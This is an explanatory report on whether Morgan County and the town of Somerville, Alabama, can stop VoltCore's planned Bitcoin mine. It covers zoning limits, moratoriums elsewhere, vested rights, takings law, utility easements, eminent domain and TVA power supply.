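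Counties may also zone around airports to keep trees and structures out of flight paths. Such rules can cover structures like VoltCore's planned 75-foot power lines, but reports on the dispute mention no airport near Union Road.

### What a county can do without zoning

Landfills are the clearest example of a lawful land use that local government can stop without zoning. Under Section 22-27-48 of the Alabama Code, the state's environmental agency cannot consider a permit for a new landfill until the local government has approved the site. On unincorporated land, the county commission makes that decision. It must hold a public hearing and, according to the Alabama Law Institute, consider factors including nearby development, roads, public safety, changes in property values and "community perception".

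People on Union Road raised nearly the same objections. If VoltCore had proposed a landfill on its 15 acres, the Morgan County Commission could have listened to those neighbors and refused, but no similar law covers Bitcoin mines or data centers.

The argument therefore needs a small correction, because a county can stop a lawful use under any power it has been granted that covers that use, even if the power isn't called zoning. The conclusion still holds unless one of the county's other powers covers a Bitcoin mine, and several come close to doing so.

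Building permits are the most obvious way a county might control land use. State law allows a county commission to adopt building codes for unincorporated areas, hire inspectors and charge fees. The commission can also adopt the National Electrical Code, a widely used set of wiring standards, after publishing a notice once a week for four weeks. The legislature has already authorized every county to pass some ordinances, so TechRadar's statement that county commissions cannot pass ordinances without first going to Montgomery, the state capital, is too broad.

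Electrical inspections could be demanding for a mine full of high-power machines, but an inspector must approve wiring that meets the code. A county code also couldn't cover power lines and other equipment on the utility's side of the meter, which on a 50-megawatt site could include some of the largest equipment. The coverage doesn't say whether Morgan County has a building code for its rural areas. Long's remark that there were "no laws at all" there suggests that it may not, though he was speaking to a reporter and may have been exaggerating.

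Subdivision rules probably don't apply to a company building a single facility on one parcel. They might apply if the developer split off the five acres that the mine apparently doesn't need and sold them for building. The county could then require proper roads and drainage for the new lots, but it could not object to the mine itself.

The county's road powers look more promising, given the neighbors' worries about heavy trucks on Union Road. Section 23-1-80 makes the commission responsible for building and maintaining safe county roads, which probably implies some power to protect them from trucks that would damage them. A weight limit would raise the cost of bringing in transformers and concrete, but it would also have to apply to farm and logging trucks, and a developer could respond by paying to strengthen the road. If the commission set a limit that only VoltCore's trucks exceeded, the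 company could argue that the county was using its road powers to zone.

A county can come closest to addressing the neighbors' complaint by regulating noise. In 2005 the legislature passed the Alabama Limited Self-Governance Act, which allows counties to adopt ordinances against certain nuisances in unincorporated areas. The powers, set out in Section 11-3A-2 of the Alabama Code (2005), cover weeds, junkyards, litter, noise, pollution, unsanitary sewage and animal control. A county can use them only after a majority of voters in its unincorporated areas approve. By 2016, 19 of Alabama's 67 counties had used the law, according to Vote Smart.

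Amendment 4 does not cover noise or pollution, according to Vote Smart's list of its subjects, so a county that wants a noise ordinance still needs the referendum. Vote Smart was therefore wrong to write that the amendment would give counties "essentially the same authority" without a vote.

The coverage of the mine doesn't mention whether Morgan County's voters have ever approved the 2005 law. If they haven't, the county can hold the referendum only alongside a primary, a general election or a special election called for another purpose. The general election of November 3, 2026, has passed, and the next regular one is in 2028.

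With the voters' approval, the commission could set a maximum noise level at the nearest houses. This would not keep the mine out, but it could force VoltCore to pay for walls, quieter fans or liquid cooling, and it would let the county enforce the company's promise of no noise pollution. A noise limit on every business in the unincorporated area would be easier to defend in court than a rule against Bitcoin mines, because the list of powers includes noise but not Bitcoin mines.

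The commission also has leverage because it can withhold incentives. Alabama's legislature lets every county reduce some taxes for new businesses and spend money on economic development projects, but it has given most counties no general power to refuse an industry. There is no known report that VoltCore has asked Morgan County for a tax break.

Sonny Brasfield, executive director of the Association of County Commissions of Alabama (ACCA), which represents all 67 commissions, told Alabama Daily News that a commission "can listen" but cannot stop a data center. He is right that it cannot stop one, but a county that had adopted a building code and won a noise referendum before the developer arrived could have done more than listen. ACCA wants the legislature to consider broader land-use powers for counties. *Alabama Counties Seek Planning Powers* (Steins, 2001) reported the same aim 25 years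 ago.

### Somerville's unused zoning power

The town is also under Dillon's Rule, but the legislature has given it much more power. Sections 11-52-70 and following let every Alabama city and town zone. Section 11-45-1 adds a broad power to pass ordinances for the safety, health, order, comfort and convenience of residents, and the town can enforce its ordinances with fines and jail. Somerville can zone by a majority vote of its council, without a local act or a referendum, but Mayor Tucker has never been able to get that majority.

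Under Section 11-52-79 of the Alabama Code (2006), the council of a town without zoning may appoint a zoning commission to recommend the first districts and rules. If it does, the commission must write a preliminary report, hold a public hearing on it and then submit a final report. The council cannot hold its own hearings or act until it has the final report. Somerville is small and may need to hire a planner to draw the map, so the 18 months of its moratorium are not excessive.

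Once it has zoning, Somerville could probably ban Bitcoin mines inside its limits. Hudson told WBHM that no federal or Alabama law requires a city to allow every legal land use somewhere, contradicting a Birmingham official who told a public hearing in June that American zoning law does. Kellen Zale, who teaches land-use law at the University of Houston, agreed with Hudson about federal law but warned that a landowner might sue over a ban as a regulatory taking, a regulation so restrictive that the government owes the owner compensation. Zale thought a town would run less risk by requiring a minimum distance between data centers and other uses, even if no plot in town was far enough from everything else to qualify.

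Somerville's powers before it has zoning are less clear. The town planned to ask the Alabama League of Municipalities, but no known report gives the League's answer.

A noise limit would be fairly safe for a town without zoning, but a flat ban on one industry would invite a lawsuit that the town might well lose. The town's best argument for a ban would rest on its general power to protect health, safety and comfort. A council can punish people for making too much noise without a zoning map, so perhaps it can also forbid a business that is bound to be noisy. But the legislature has set out a separate procedure, including public hearings, for deciding which uses may go where, and that procedure would serve little purpose if a council could reach the same result with an ordinary ordinance. Almon treated zoning as a power that towns have only by delegation, and Section 89 of the Alabama Constitution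 forbids towns to pass laws that conflict with the state's general laws.

Town zoning would not have kept the mine off Union Road, because it would have applied only within the town limits.

### How far the town can reach

An Alabama town has some authority beyond its limits. Under Section 11-40-10 of the Alabama Code, a town of Somerville's size ordinarily has a police jurisdiction that covers the land within a mile and a half of its limits. The town's police and sanitary ordinances apply there. If the town has its own building code, it can apply that there too, in place of the county's.

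A town's zoning does not normally apply in its police jurisdiction. The airport hazard law in the Alabama Code (2023) expressly allows a town's airport zoning to cover that area. The legislature would have had little reason to add this provision if ordinary town zoning already applied there.

The coverage doesn't give the distance from VoltCore's plot to the town limits. If the plot is within a mile and a half, a town noise ordinance might apply to the mine. Unlike a county ordinance, the council could pass it without waiting for an election. The noise limit would have to apply to everyone in the town and the ring around it, including people with sawmills, grain dryers or loud trucks, and some of them might object to it as much as VoltCore would.

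Planning jurisdiction is a separate power that lets a town's planning commission approve or reject subdivisions outside the town limits. The 2006 text of Section 11-52-30 set its reach at five miles, and some older accounts still give that figure. The Alabama Law Institute reports that it is now a mile and a half, unless a local act passed since the start of 2023 extends it to three. Where the planning areas of two towns would overlap, the boundary runs halfway between them. A town needs a planning commission to use this power, and it is unclear from the coverage whether Somerville has one. Like the county's subdivision rules, the power only controls the division of land into lots, and VoltCore may never divide its land.

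Alabama towns can annex land, so Somerville's remaining option is to bring the plot inside its limits, where the council could zone it. The simplest method requires a petition from all the owners of the land, and VoltCore's side has no reason to sign one.

Alabama also allows annexation by a local vote, without every owner's agreement. Section 11-42-2 requires written consent from the owners of at least 60% of the acreage and from some of the voters who live there. If the developer refused to sign for its 15 acres, the proposed area would have to be at least 37.5 acres, even if every other owner signed. That is a small area for the countryside, and the neighbors seem united. But the area would also have to adjoin the town, so the number of owners who must agree depends on how far the plot is from town. Those owners would become subject to town taxes and ordinances, which some may have moved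 to the country to avoid.

The legislature could also redraw the limits with a local act. But if Morgan County's legislators were willing to pass one, they could instead give the county zoning power, which could also protect people on other rural roads.

Annexation alone would change little, because Somerville currently has no zoning. The council would also have to adopt zoning districts and rules before the developer had built or spent enough to claim a vested right, which is a right to finish a project under the old rules. Neither the town nor the neighbors are known to have proposed annexing the site.

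## What a moratorium is and when it binds

Somerville's council adopted its moratorium to gain time to write zoning rules, which is how most local governments use moratoriums. According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* page on its own data center pause, a moratorium temporarily stops a local government from issuing new approvals such as zoning or building permits. It does not halt projects already approved.

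A moratorium has a time limit, unlike a ban. It also differs from a zoning change because it leaves the rules as they are and only stops officials from issuing permits under them. Governments often impose one while they prepare new rules, because developers who expect stricter rules may otherwise rush to get permits under the old ones. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide that recommends moratoriums.

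Some resolutions only state an opinion or order a study. Commissioners in Bay County, Florida, told their staff to examine the effects of large data centers and make proposals, possibly including a moratorium. LCP News' *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers* described the vote as notice that a moratorium or ban might follow. Developers could continue as before until the county adopted one.

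### Four conditions

A moratorium normally works by withholding a permit, so it can stop only a developer who needs one. For it to bind, the government must also have legal power to regulate the activity, jurisdiction over the site, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. A government with broad enough power can instead forbid the activity directly, even if the activity requires no permit.

Woodbury County, Iowa's *Twelve (12) month Moratorium on the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications* cites the state laws under which the county regulates land outside its towns, and it names the applications for that land that officials must stop handling. In Milton, Georgia, City Attorney Ken Jarrard also tied the pause to an existing power. He told the council in June that it would not be unusual for "a local government with zoning power" to adopt one, according to the City of Milton's *Council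 enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026).

Morgan County clearly has jurisdiction, because the plot off Union Road is on unincorporated land, but it does not clearly meet the other conditions. It has no general zoning power, so it has no zoning permit to withhold, and nobody has named another county permit that VoltCore needs. If the county does require building permits, it could not easily refuse one to a company that met the code. The coverage also mentions no penalty. Long called the measure a "message", which describes its legal effect quite accurately.

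Somerville has more power than the county, including the power to punish violations, but it lacks jurisdiction over VoltCore's land. TechRadar called the town's moratorium as unenforceable as the county's. That is true on VoltCore's land, but the moratorium may be partly enforceable against a project inside Somerville.

An Alabama town's zoning ordinarily stops at the town limits, but some other states let cities zone land outside theirs. Mattoon, Illinois, adopted a moratorium in September that also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city, because the city has zoning authority there, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

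### Cullman, Fort Payne and Cumberland County

Cullman, a city in the county south of Morgan, adopted a one-year moratorium in June that, as written, meets all four conditions. Blevins (2026) reported in *Cullman, Fort Payne join growing list of Alabama cities* that each day of a violation is a separate offense, and that the city can ask a court for an injunction or treat the project as a public nuisance. City staff must use the year to study effects such as noise and water use and to recommend zoning changes. The council can end the pause early or extend it.

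The word "resolution" alone does not show that a measure is nonbinding, since Blevins used it for Cullman's. How a measure defines what it covers can matter more. Cullman's definition includes server farms and "similar large-scale operations" but exempts existing permitted facilities and small server rooms. It probably covers a Bitcoin mine, though a miner could dispute this. Chatham County, North Carolina, avoided that dispute by naming cryptocurrency mining as a separate land use in its moratorium.

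Fort Payne, in Alabama's northeast corner, adopted a six-month pause on June 16, although no data center developer had contacted the city. It already had a zoning ordinance, but the ordinance did not mention data centers, and the city's zoning administrator, Nick Brown, said the city would have little control over where they went. Under the draft rules, data centers would mostly be limited to the heavy industrial district, and each would need a public hearing and approval from the zoning board. The planning commission also discussed keeping them 1,000 feet from residential property lines. Somerville's council wants to use a moratorium the same way, but Fort Payne's task was much shorter because it only had to amend a zoning ordinance, not create one.

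At a single meeting in June, commissioners in Cumberland County, Tennessee, adopted the state's County Powers Act and then used it to approve a two-year moratorium on building or operating data centers, according to 3B Media's *Cumberland County Approves Two-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026). The act lets a county take on some powers of Tennessee cities, including the power to regulate uses of property that harm health or safety.

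A developer could still argue in court that two years is too long, or that a general power over health and safety does not include halting an industry. But Cumberland County would have a statute to rely on. Morgan County's commissioners could not have done the same in one evening, because Alabama's closest equivalent, the 2005 self-governance law, requires a referendum.

### Hill County acts without authority

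On May 12, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, voted 3–2 to stop new data centers larger than 1,000 square feet, along with power plants and large batteries, on unincorporated land for up to a year. The county attorney, David Holmes, had advised against the moratorium, telling them he did not believe they had the authority, The Lakelander reported. Holmes said Texas law gives cities, but not counties, a limited power to adopt moratoriums.

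Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, was more hopeful. He told The Texas Tribune that the county was on "good grounds" because its measure had an end date and officials wanted to study risks to health and safety. He also said Texas had no good test case. His reasons would help show that the pause was sensible, but they do not resolve Holmes's objection that the legislature had never given counties the power to impose one.

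Hood County, where the Granbury mine is, had been more cautious. Its commissioners rejected a six-month pause after State Senator Paul Bettencourt argued that counties have only the powers the constitution or a statute expressly gives them, The Texas Tribune reported.

On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued Hill County in federal court, seeking $100 million over a planned 1,235-megawatt data center. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) cites a letter signed earlier by Shane Brassell, the county judge (in Texas, the elected head of the county government), confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. Brassell cast the deciding vote for the moratorium at the May meeting after saying of it, according to the company, "it's illegal."

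The moratorium seems to have hurt the developer even if it was invalid. The operator of most of the Texas power grid was running a one-time planning round for large electricity users. To stay in it, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. RCM Hill had been able to do this while the county required no such approval. The company claimed that after the vote it could no longer do so and risked a delay of a year or more, and that investors had lost interest in funding a $61.75 million deposit.

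A company suing for damages has good reason to emphasize its losses, but Brassell described a similar effect. He told Goldenstein (2026), a Texas Tribune reporter, that some less desirable projects had left the county, and he considered the moratorium a success for that reason. He also learned more about developers' plans, which Texas did not require them to share with the county, because companies began calling him once the proposal appeared on the public agenda.

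The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium on June 4 and replaced it with a checklist for developers, which Brassell said was based on existing state laws. The lawsuit was still active after the repeal, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

Morgan County's measure is less likely to deter a developer. No known report describes a rule making VoltCore's power connection depend on local approvals. Long has also publicly admitted that the county cannot enforce its moratorium, which probably reassures VoltCore's potential lenders. His admission also helps the county, because a company has little reason to sue over a measure that isn't stopping it.

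### Birmingham and vested rights

Even a moratorium that meets all four conditions usually has to exempt some projects. A developer can acquire a vested right to finish a project under the old rules, but when this happens varies by state. Some states protect a developer who has filed a complete application. Many require a valid permit, followed by substantial spending or construction in good faith. In Alabama, it isn't always clear when a developer has a vested right, according to WBHM.

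The issue has divided people in Birmingham, where the technology company Nebius is building a 300-megawatt AI data center in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood. According to WBHM's *Court hearing in case challenging Birmingham data center to resume next month* (2026), city planners learned of the project in early October 2025. The city announced on December 16 that it was considering a pause on data center applications, then issued the first permit for the site on January 7. The council adopted the moratorium in March.

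The moratorium covered new or expanding data centers above 20 megawatts, according to *Alabama Moratoria*, an online list of such measures by mjbommar. The city treated Nebius as exempt because of its earlier permits. In June the council adopted permanent rules that would bar this type of data center from the site, but the city says they do not apply to Nebius either.

Some residents accuse the developers of rushing to beat the moratorium. Their *Nebius Filed First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists six permits with fees of about $34.9 million. According to BirminghamWatch's *New legal filing suggests Birmingham helped developers evade data center moratorium* (2026), they argue that the developers sped up the process after the December announcement and so should not be able to use their own losses as a reason to keep the project going. Charles Prueter, a lawyer for Nebius, told reporters that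 a city does not change the law by announcing that it is considering something.

Prueter's argument is stronger if haste is the only complaint. A developer who applies for a permit while the law allows it is doing nothing unusual. Some states let a city apply a rule that was pending when the developer applied, but Birmingham chose not to. Blake Hudson, the law school dean, told WBHM that exempting Nebius was probably the city's safest course. Officials may expect to do better in court against the neighbors than against the developer.

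The neighbors, including Rob Sansome, who lives about 800 feet from the site, also argue that the permits were never valid. Sansome and Hilley (2026) argued in *Plaintiffs' Combined Response and Objection to Defendants' Joint Brief* that Birmingham's zoning ordinance prohibits any use it does not list, and that it did not list data centers. Katrina Thomas, the city's planning director, had placed the project in an existing category under a clause that lets her match an unlisted use to the most comparable listed one. She testified that the city had classified earlier data centers in the valley the same way, and that refusing Nebius would therefore have been arbitrary.

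If the neighbors are right about the permits, the timing matters much less, because a developer generally cannot gain a vested right from a permit the city had no power to issue. In *Defendants' Joint Brief Regarding Threshold Dispositive Issues*, the city and the companies argued that the neighbors should have used the city's appeal process first. Judge Javan Patton Crayton ruled in July that the classification was a question of law. That probably helps the neighbors, since Alabama courts can excuse people from the appeal process when a case raises only legal questions. The hearing on whether to suspend construction was due to resume on August 12, but no known report gives the result.

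A cryptocurrency project in North Carolina has fared better against a moratorium. Chatham County adopted a 12-month pause in February, and the developer, ECO TIP West, sued. The company said it had already invested $11 million in a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry and had acquired vested rights before the pause, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). A state judge later exempted the project, which would serve cryptocurrency miners, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

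Two other developers have had less success. *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* (Akers) reported in October that a federal court had largely dismissed DC BLOX's challenge to Nashville's moratorium. The company had been inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, but the judge left it free to sue again. *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (Drew, 2026) reports that in November a court in Greene County, Missouri, refused an injunction to a company that called the county's moratorium illegal and harmful to its business. A court can refuse an injunction without finding the measure lawful.

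### When a pause becomes a taking

A landowner with no vested right can still argue that a moratorium is a regulatory taking. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has long held that a regulation can restrict property so severely that it counts as a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is almost always a taking. For less severe rules, courts follow *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the owner's financial loss, the expectations behind the owner's investment and the character of the government's action.

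The leading case on temporary halts is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the stricter rule from *Lucas* should apply because they had lost all use of their property during that time.

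The court disagreed, 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a temporary halt cannot make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the halt ends. He concluded that courts should weigh the *Penn Central* factors, with the length of the halt as one consideration among several. He added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but he declined to make that a fixed limit. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist compared the agency's action to the government taking a lease on the land, which it would have to pay for.

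RCM Hill's lawsuit shows how difficult such a claim can be. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland, most of which the county's appraisers valued at $7,100 an acre, so roughly 93% of the price depended on being able to build. But the land kept its farm value, the moratorium could last at most a year, and the company had spent nearly $1 million, a hundredth of what it was seeking. Its strongest answer is that missing the power grid deadline could have lost it its place and delayed the project well beyond the end of the moratorium. The law firm K&L Gates wrote in *Machines Fight Back* (2026) that a developer's best argument in Texas was perhaps that the county lacks authority.

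Somerville's 18-month pause is longer than the year Stevens mentioned, but a town that has to create zoning from scratch can justify the extra time. VoltCore would struggle to claim a taking, since neither moratorium has stopped it from using its land.

### Can a city ban data centers for good?

A permanent ban lacks the end date that can make a moratorium more acceptable to a court, and officials disagree about whether cities may adopt one. Hunter Garrison, a Birmingham official, said at the June hearing on the city's new rules, "We cannot ban data centers" (Blevins, 2026, *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*). The council instead set 20 conditions for the largest centers, including a 500-foot distance from residential districts and noise studies before and after construction. John Hilley, the Sansomes' neighbor, objected that a study without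 a noise limit "does not require the facility to reduce the noise."

Hudson and Kellen Zale, the Houston law professor, rejected Garrison's claim that federal zoning law forbids a ban. Zale pointed to recent measures in two Texas cities. San Marcos banned data centers citywide, while Kerrville adopted restrictions that effectively keep them out. Nobody had sued San Marcos when Zale spoke to WBHM, but she thought it had taken the greater legal risk.

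WBHM suggested that Garrison might have been thinking of a Michigan law. It quoted a remark, apparently Garrison's, that OpenAI had sued a rural community there for trying to ban data centers outright, and that the community had lost. No court record of such a suit is known. The closest match is a dispute in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, over a data center intended for OpenAI's use. The developer Related Digital and local landowners, not OpenAI, sued in 2025 after the township refused to rezone farmland, and the township settled.

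WBHM also overstated Michigan's law when it reported that local governments there cannot ban any particular land use. Section 207 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act forbids zoning that completely excludes a lawful use for which there is a demonstrated need in the area, unless the community has no suitable place for it. A developer would therefore have to show a need for the data center. Alabama has no similar law, according to Hudson, so a developer in an Alabama city would more likely rely on a takings claim.

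### Somerville with different facts

If VoltCore's plot were inside the town, the June 30 moratorium would at least cover it. The town would still have no zoning permit to withhold, so it would have to defend the pause as a health and safety measure. VoltCore might well sue, as RCM Hill did. Somerville would have a better case than Hill County because Alabama has given its towns the power to zone, and the council could argue that it needed the pause to use that power.

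If the town had also adopted zoning years ago, as Mayor Tucker wanted, the council could have copied Cullman's moratorium. It might not have needed one, since a residential district would probably have excluded the mine. But old zoning ordinances rarely mention Bitcoin mines, and a planning official might have put the project in an existing category, as Thomas did in Birmingham.

The outcome would also have changed if Somerville had had zoning and had issued permits for a mine inside its limits before the neighbors organized. VoltCore could then have claimed a vested right, especially if it had started building. A moratorium would have come too late, and the neighbors would have had to show, like the Sansomes, that the permits were unlawful.

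VoltCore has no zoning permit because it never needed one. If the legislature gave Morgan County zoning power next year, the company would have to base any claim to a vested right on what it had built or spent by then. Buying the land and marking out utility lines would probably not be enough, but a poured foundation might be.

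## Easements, rights-of-way and the power supply

VoltCore needed nobody's permission to build on its own plot, but the mine needed a power line, and the planned route crossed land belonging to four other owners. In its June coverage, 1819 News treated a refusal by these owners as enough to stop the project. Their consent was probably the quickest way to connect the site, but a utility can often build along a public road instead or ask a court to order owners to give up the land it needs.

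### What the landowners could refuse

A landowner who grants an easement still owns the land, but the utility gains a lasting right to build and repair its line there. In *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026), David Needham, a lawyer who represents landowners in Georgia, says that permanent utility easements stay with a property after its sale. Some forbid permanent structures under the wires or let the utility add equipment later. VoltCore's offer includes one year of free internet service, which looks small compared with a restriction that could remain after the mine closes.

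The four owners could refuse to sign, but a refusal does not protect them from eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Section 23 of the Alabama Constitution bars taking private property for a corporation's use without the owner's consent, but it lets the legislature give corporations a right-of-way over other people's land if they pay for it first.

VoltCore cannot take land by eminent domain, but Joe Wheeler Electric probably can. It is a cooperative, meaning that its customers own it and elect its board. Section 37-6-3 of the Alabama Code gives electric cooperatives the power of eminent domain. In 2005, Alabama restricted the taking of land for private development, but those limits apply to cities and counties.

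A utility that wants to use eminent domain in Alabama must first try to buy the land or easement. If that fails, it can file a case in the county's probate court. The owners can argue there that the law does not allow the taking. If they lose, the judge appoints three local commissioners to set the compensation, and either side can appeal to the circuit court and ask for a jury.

The four owners' best argument would be that a line serving one private company is not for public use. A utility would answer that it must serve every customer in its area, and that a new line strengthens the network for other customers. Courts usually defer to utilities on this point, though a line that served only VoltCore would be harder to defend than one that also served a town.

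Jigowatt, a cryptocurrency miner in Stanton County, Nebraska, made almost the same request when it sought to go from 20 megawatts to 70, an increase equal to VoltCore's whole load. The expansion required a new transmission line to a substation across the road from the mine, according to Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska crypto company wants to get bigger*. The Nebraska Public Power District told residents that the line would meet growing demand and improve reliability in three counties. The district offered landowners payment through its agents and later turned to eminent domain over their objections.

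Eminent domain can affect negotiations even when utilities rarely use it. Georgia Power told Hong that it uses eminent domain in fewer than 1% of its land deals and had done so five times in the past year. Its offers start at 125% of the appraised value. Landowners weighing an offer know that the company can go to court if they refuse.

Joe Wheeler is not known to have threatened to take the four owners' land. Its board may be reluctant to sue its own customers to help a company that has not yet built anything, and a contested case could take many months. The refusals therefore gave the owners time and a better bargaining position, but probably not a veto.

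### What a county can require along its roads

A company that uses a public right-of-way deals mainly with whoever controls the road, so it may not need agreements with the households alongside. TechRadar cited no law for the claim that the county could not refuse the developer's utilities.

Alabama law gives that claim some support. Section 23-1-85 of the Code gives companies authorized to build electric, telegraph or telephone lines the right to place them along the margins of public highways, but the county may remove or change them. It does not mention water or gas pipes, which are covered by other laws. Section 37-6-3 lets electric cooperatives use public roads if they meet the road authority's requirements.

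Section 220 of the state constitution requires a utility to get the consent of a city, town or village before using its streets, but it does not mention counties. If part of VoltCore's power line had to run along Somerville's streets, the town council might therefore have more say over it than the county commission has on Union Road. But Joe Wheeler may already have the town's general consent, and the line could avoid the town entirely.

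Morgan County can still set conditions, because Section 23-1-80, which puts the commission in charge of county roads, also lets it regulate their use. The commission could reasonably require drawings of the planned work, a minimum depth for pipes, safe distances between poles and traffic, and a bond (money the company forfeits if it leaves the road damaged). It could also make the company repair the pavement and keep a lane open.

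The county could defend a rule that protected the road much more easily than one that protected the neighbors from a Bitcoin mine. If it approved a water pipe to a chicken farm but refused an identical pipe to VoltCore, the refusal would face the same objection as a truck weight limit aimed at the mine. Conditions that applied to every utility could raise the project's cost and perhaps delay it by some weeks, but would be unlikely to stop it.

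The neighbors might also have an objection based on who owns the ground under the road. A county sometimes owns it, but may hold only an easement for public travel over land that still belongs to the people on either side. State courts disagree about whether a new utility line on such an easement is an extra burden for which those owners should be paid. Coverage of the dispute leaves out whether Morgan County owns the land under Union Road or holds only an easement. It also leaves out the width of the right-of-way, which matters a great deal for a power line. Both facts should be in public records.

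### No known route for 50 megawatts

In June, VoltCore sought easements for transmission lines, NBC Palm Springs reported. The August work that PCWPlus listed was for water, gas and AT&T lines, so the August reports are not evidence that VoltCore had solved its main problem.

Even the markings are weaker evidence than they seem. Anyone planning to dig in Alabama must give notice, and utilities then mark their existing underground lines with blue paint for drinking water, yellow for gas, orange for communications and red for electricity. The marks on Union Road may have shown old pipes and cables rather than planned ones, though they would still suggest that somebody intended to dig. The absence of electricity from PCWPlus's list is also weak evidence, since crews would have no reason to mark the road for overhead wires.

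An ordinary rural power line could not supply the mine. Many local lines run at about 12,500 volts and can safely carry around 10 megawatts, so VoltCore would need roughly five of them, each loaded to its limit, to get 50 megawatts. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current. The mine would need about 2,300 amperes at 12,500 volts, about 630 at 46,000 volts, and only about 180 at 161,000 volts, a common level on TVA's network. The developer therefore needed a high-voltage line and almost certainly a substation, where transformers would lower the voltage for the computers.

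A high-voltage line can follow a road, but it needs more room than a telephone cable because its wires swing in the wind and utilities cut back trees that could fall on them. NBC Palm Springs mentioned "75-foot high-voltage power lines" without saying what the 75 feet measured. It could be the height of the poles or the width of the cleared strip, since 75 feet is a normal strip width for a smaller transmission line. If Union Road's right-of-way is narrower than the strip the line needs, Joe Wheeler might have to buy easements from owners beside the road, even with every pole on public land. The four landowners could then keep some of their leverage, depending on which side of the road the line followed.

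The utility could also bury the line, which would need a narrower strip of land but usually costs several times as much. Or it could approach the site from another direction and negotiate with different neighbors. Any of these options might work, but there is no known report that Joe Wheeler has chosen one or signed a contract with VoltCore.

The developer could also use the gas line to generate electricity on its own land. To produce 50 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 50,000 homes, engines that were 40% efficient would need about 10 million cubic feet of gas a day. A pipe meant for houses or a small office could not carry that much. A power plant of this size would also need an air permit from the state's environmental agency, which would leave a public record. No application is known, and a small gas connection would fit VoltCore's offer to bring gas to neighbors' houses.

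### Joe Wheeler Electric and TVA

VoltCore has to deal with both Joe Wheeler, which would deliver the electricity, and TVA, which generates it and runs the region's high-voltage network. A request for 50 megawatts would lead to engineering studies of whether nearby lines and substations could carry the load, what the utilities would have to build and how much VoltCore should pay.

If the Joe Wheeler cooperative has enough capacity, its board probably cannot reject VoltCore just because the neighbors oppose the mine. Alabama gives electric suppliers their own service areas, so a customer generally cannot choose another utility. In return, a utility ordinarily has to serve everyone in its area who accepts its terms and pays the cost of connection. But Joe Wheeler does not have to deliver 50 megawatts on VoltCore's schedule. It can require the company to wait for new equipment and pay for it.

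Neighbors who buy their power from Joe Wheeler have some influence over the cooperative that they do not have over VoltCore. They can vote in its board elections and ask its directors about the route, the contract and the risk to other customers. A new board would still have to respect the duty to serve, but it could insist on strong financial protections and avoid eminent domain while another route was available.

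TVA may also have to build or change part of the connection. It has its own federal power to take land for transmission lines, so it might still be able to take the land if Joe Wheeler's board refused to use eminent domain. As a federal agency, TVA must consider the environmental effects of new lines before it builds them. A long line could lead to a public study, though short ones often qualify for a simpler review.

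TVA is willing to power some Bitcoin mines. The electricity board in Russellville, which buys its power from TVA, leases land to the Synergy South mine. In a story about mines coming to Memphis, which also uses TVA power, WUOT (2024) showed a container building at a site linked to the mining company Merkle Standard. These examples do not show what terms TVA would offer a new mine in 2026.

TVA's board reviews individual requests for more than 100 megawatts, as it did in 2024 when the AI company xAI wanted 150 megawatts in Memphis. VoltCore's 50-megawatt mine is well below that threshold, so TVA's staff could handle its request without a public board vote.

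TVA has also been considering a separate rate class, or set of prices, for data centers. It wrote to 153 local power companies in February to begin the process, according to Elk Valley Times' *Commission votes to not allow data centers in county*. The newspaper, relying on other media reports, wrote that data centers and AI facilities made up 18% to 20% of TVA's industrial load and that TVA expected their demand to double by 2030. Officials said they wanted to protect the region's 10 million residents from paying for grid upgrades. When the article came out, TVA expected to consider the proposal at a board meeting in August.

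The new class would affect VoltCore only if its definition covered the mine. A rule for "data centers" might include Bitcoin mines, exclude them or set a minimum size above the mine's 50 megawatts. At full power, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the mine $12,000 a day, about a quarter of its estimated income at early December's prices. A higher rate could make the mine a bad investment, even though it would not prohibit construction.

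### Alabama's law on large electricity contracts

Alabama passed a law in 2026 to protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centers, but it almost certainly does not apply to VoltCore. Senate Bill 270 became Act 2026-610 on April 17, according to the Alabama Legislature's official bill history. Under the final text, Alabama Legislature's *SB270* (2026), the Public Service Commission can find that a contract serves the public interest only if the commission expects the data center to pay the extra costs of serving it, such as new lines, power generation and fuel. The commission must also expect the contract to promote benefits for the utility's other customers.

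The commission can consider whether the contract could lower other customers' costs, make the power system more efficient or help the local economy. The law does not specify how much weight to give each factor, and it does not require a promise that other customers' bills will fall.

The law took effect on October 1. It covers contracts for an expected peak demand of at least 150 megawatts, so it does not apply to VoltCore's 50-megawatt mine. The threshold applies to demand on "one or more contiguous parcels", so a developer cannot easily avoid it by dividing one site into three adjoining lots. To be covered, a customer must also meet the definition of a data processing center in a state tax law and operate only for data processing. A large Bitcoin mine might dispute that it fits that definition.

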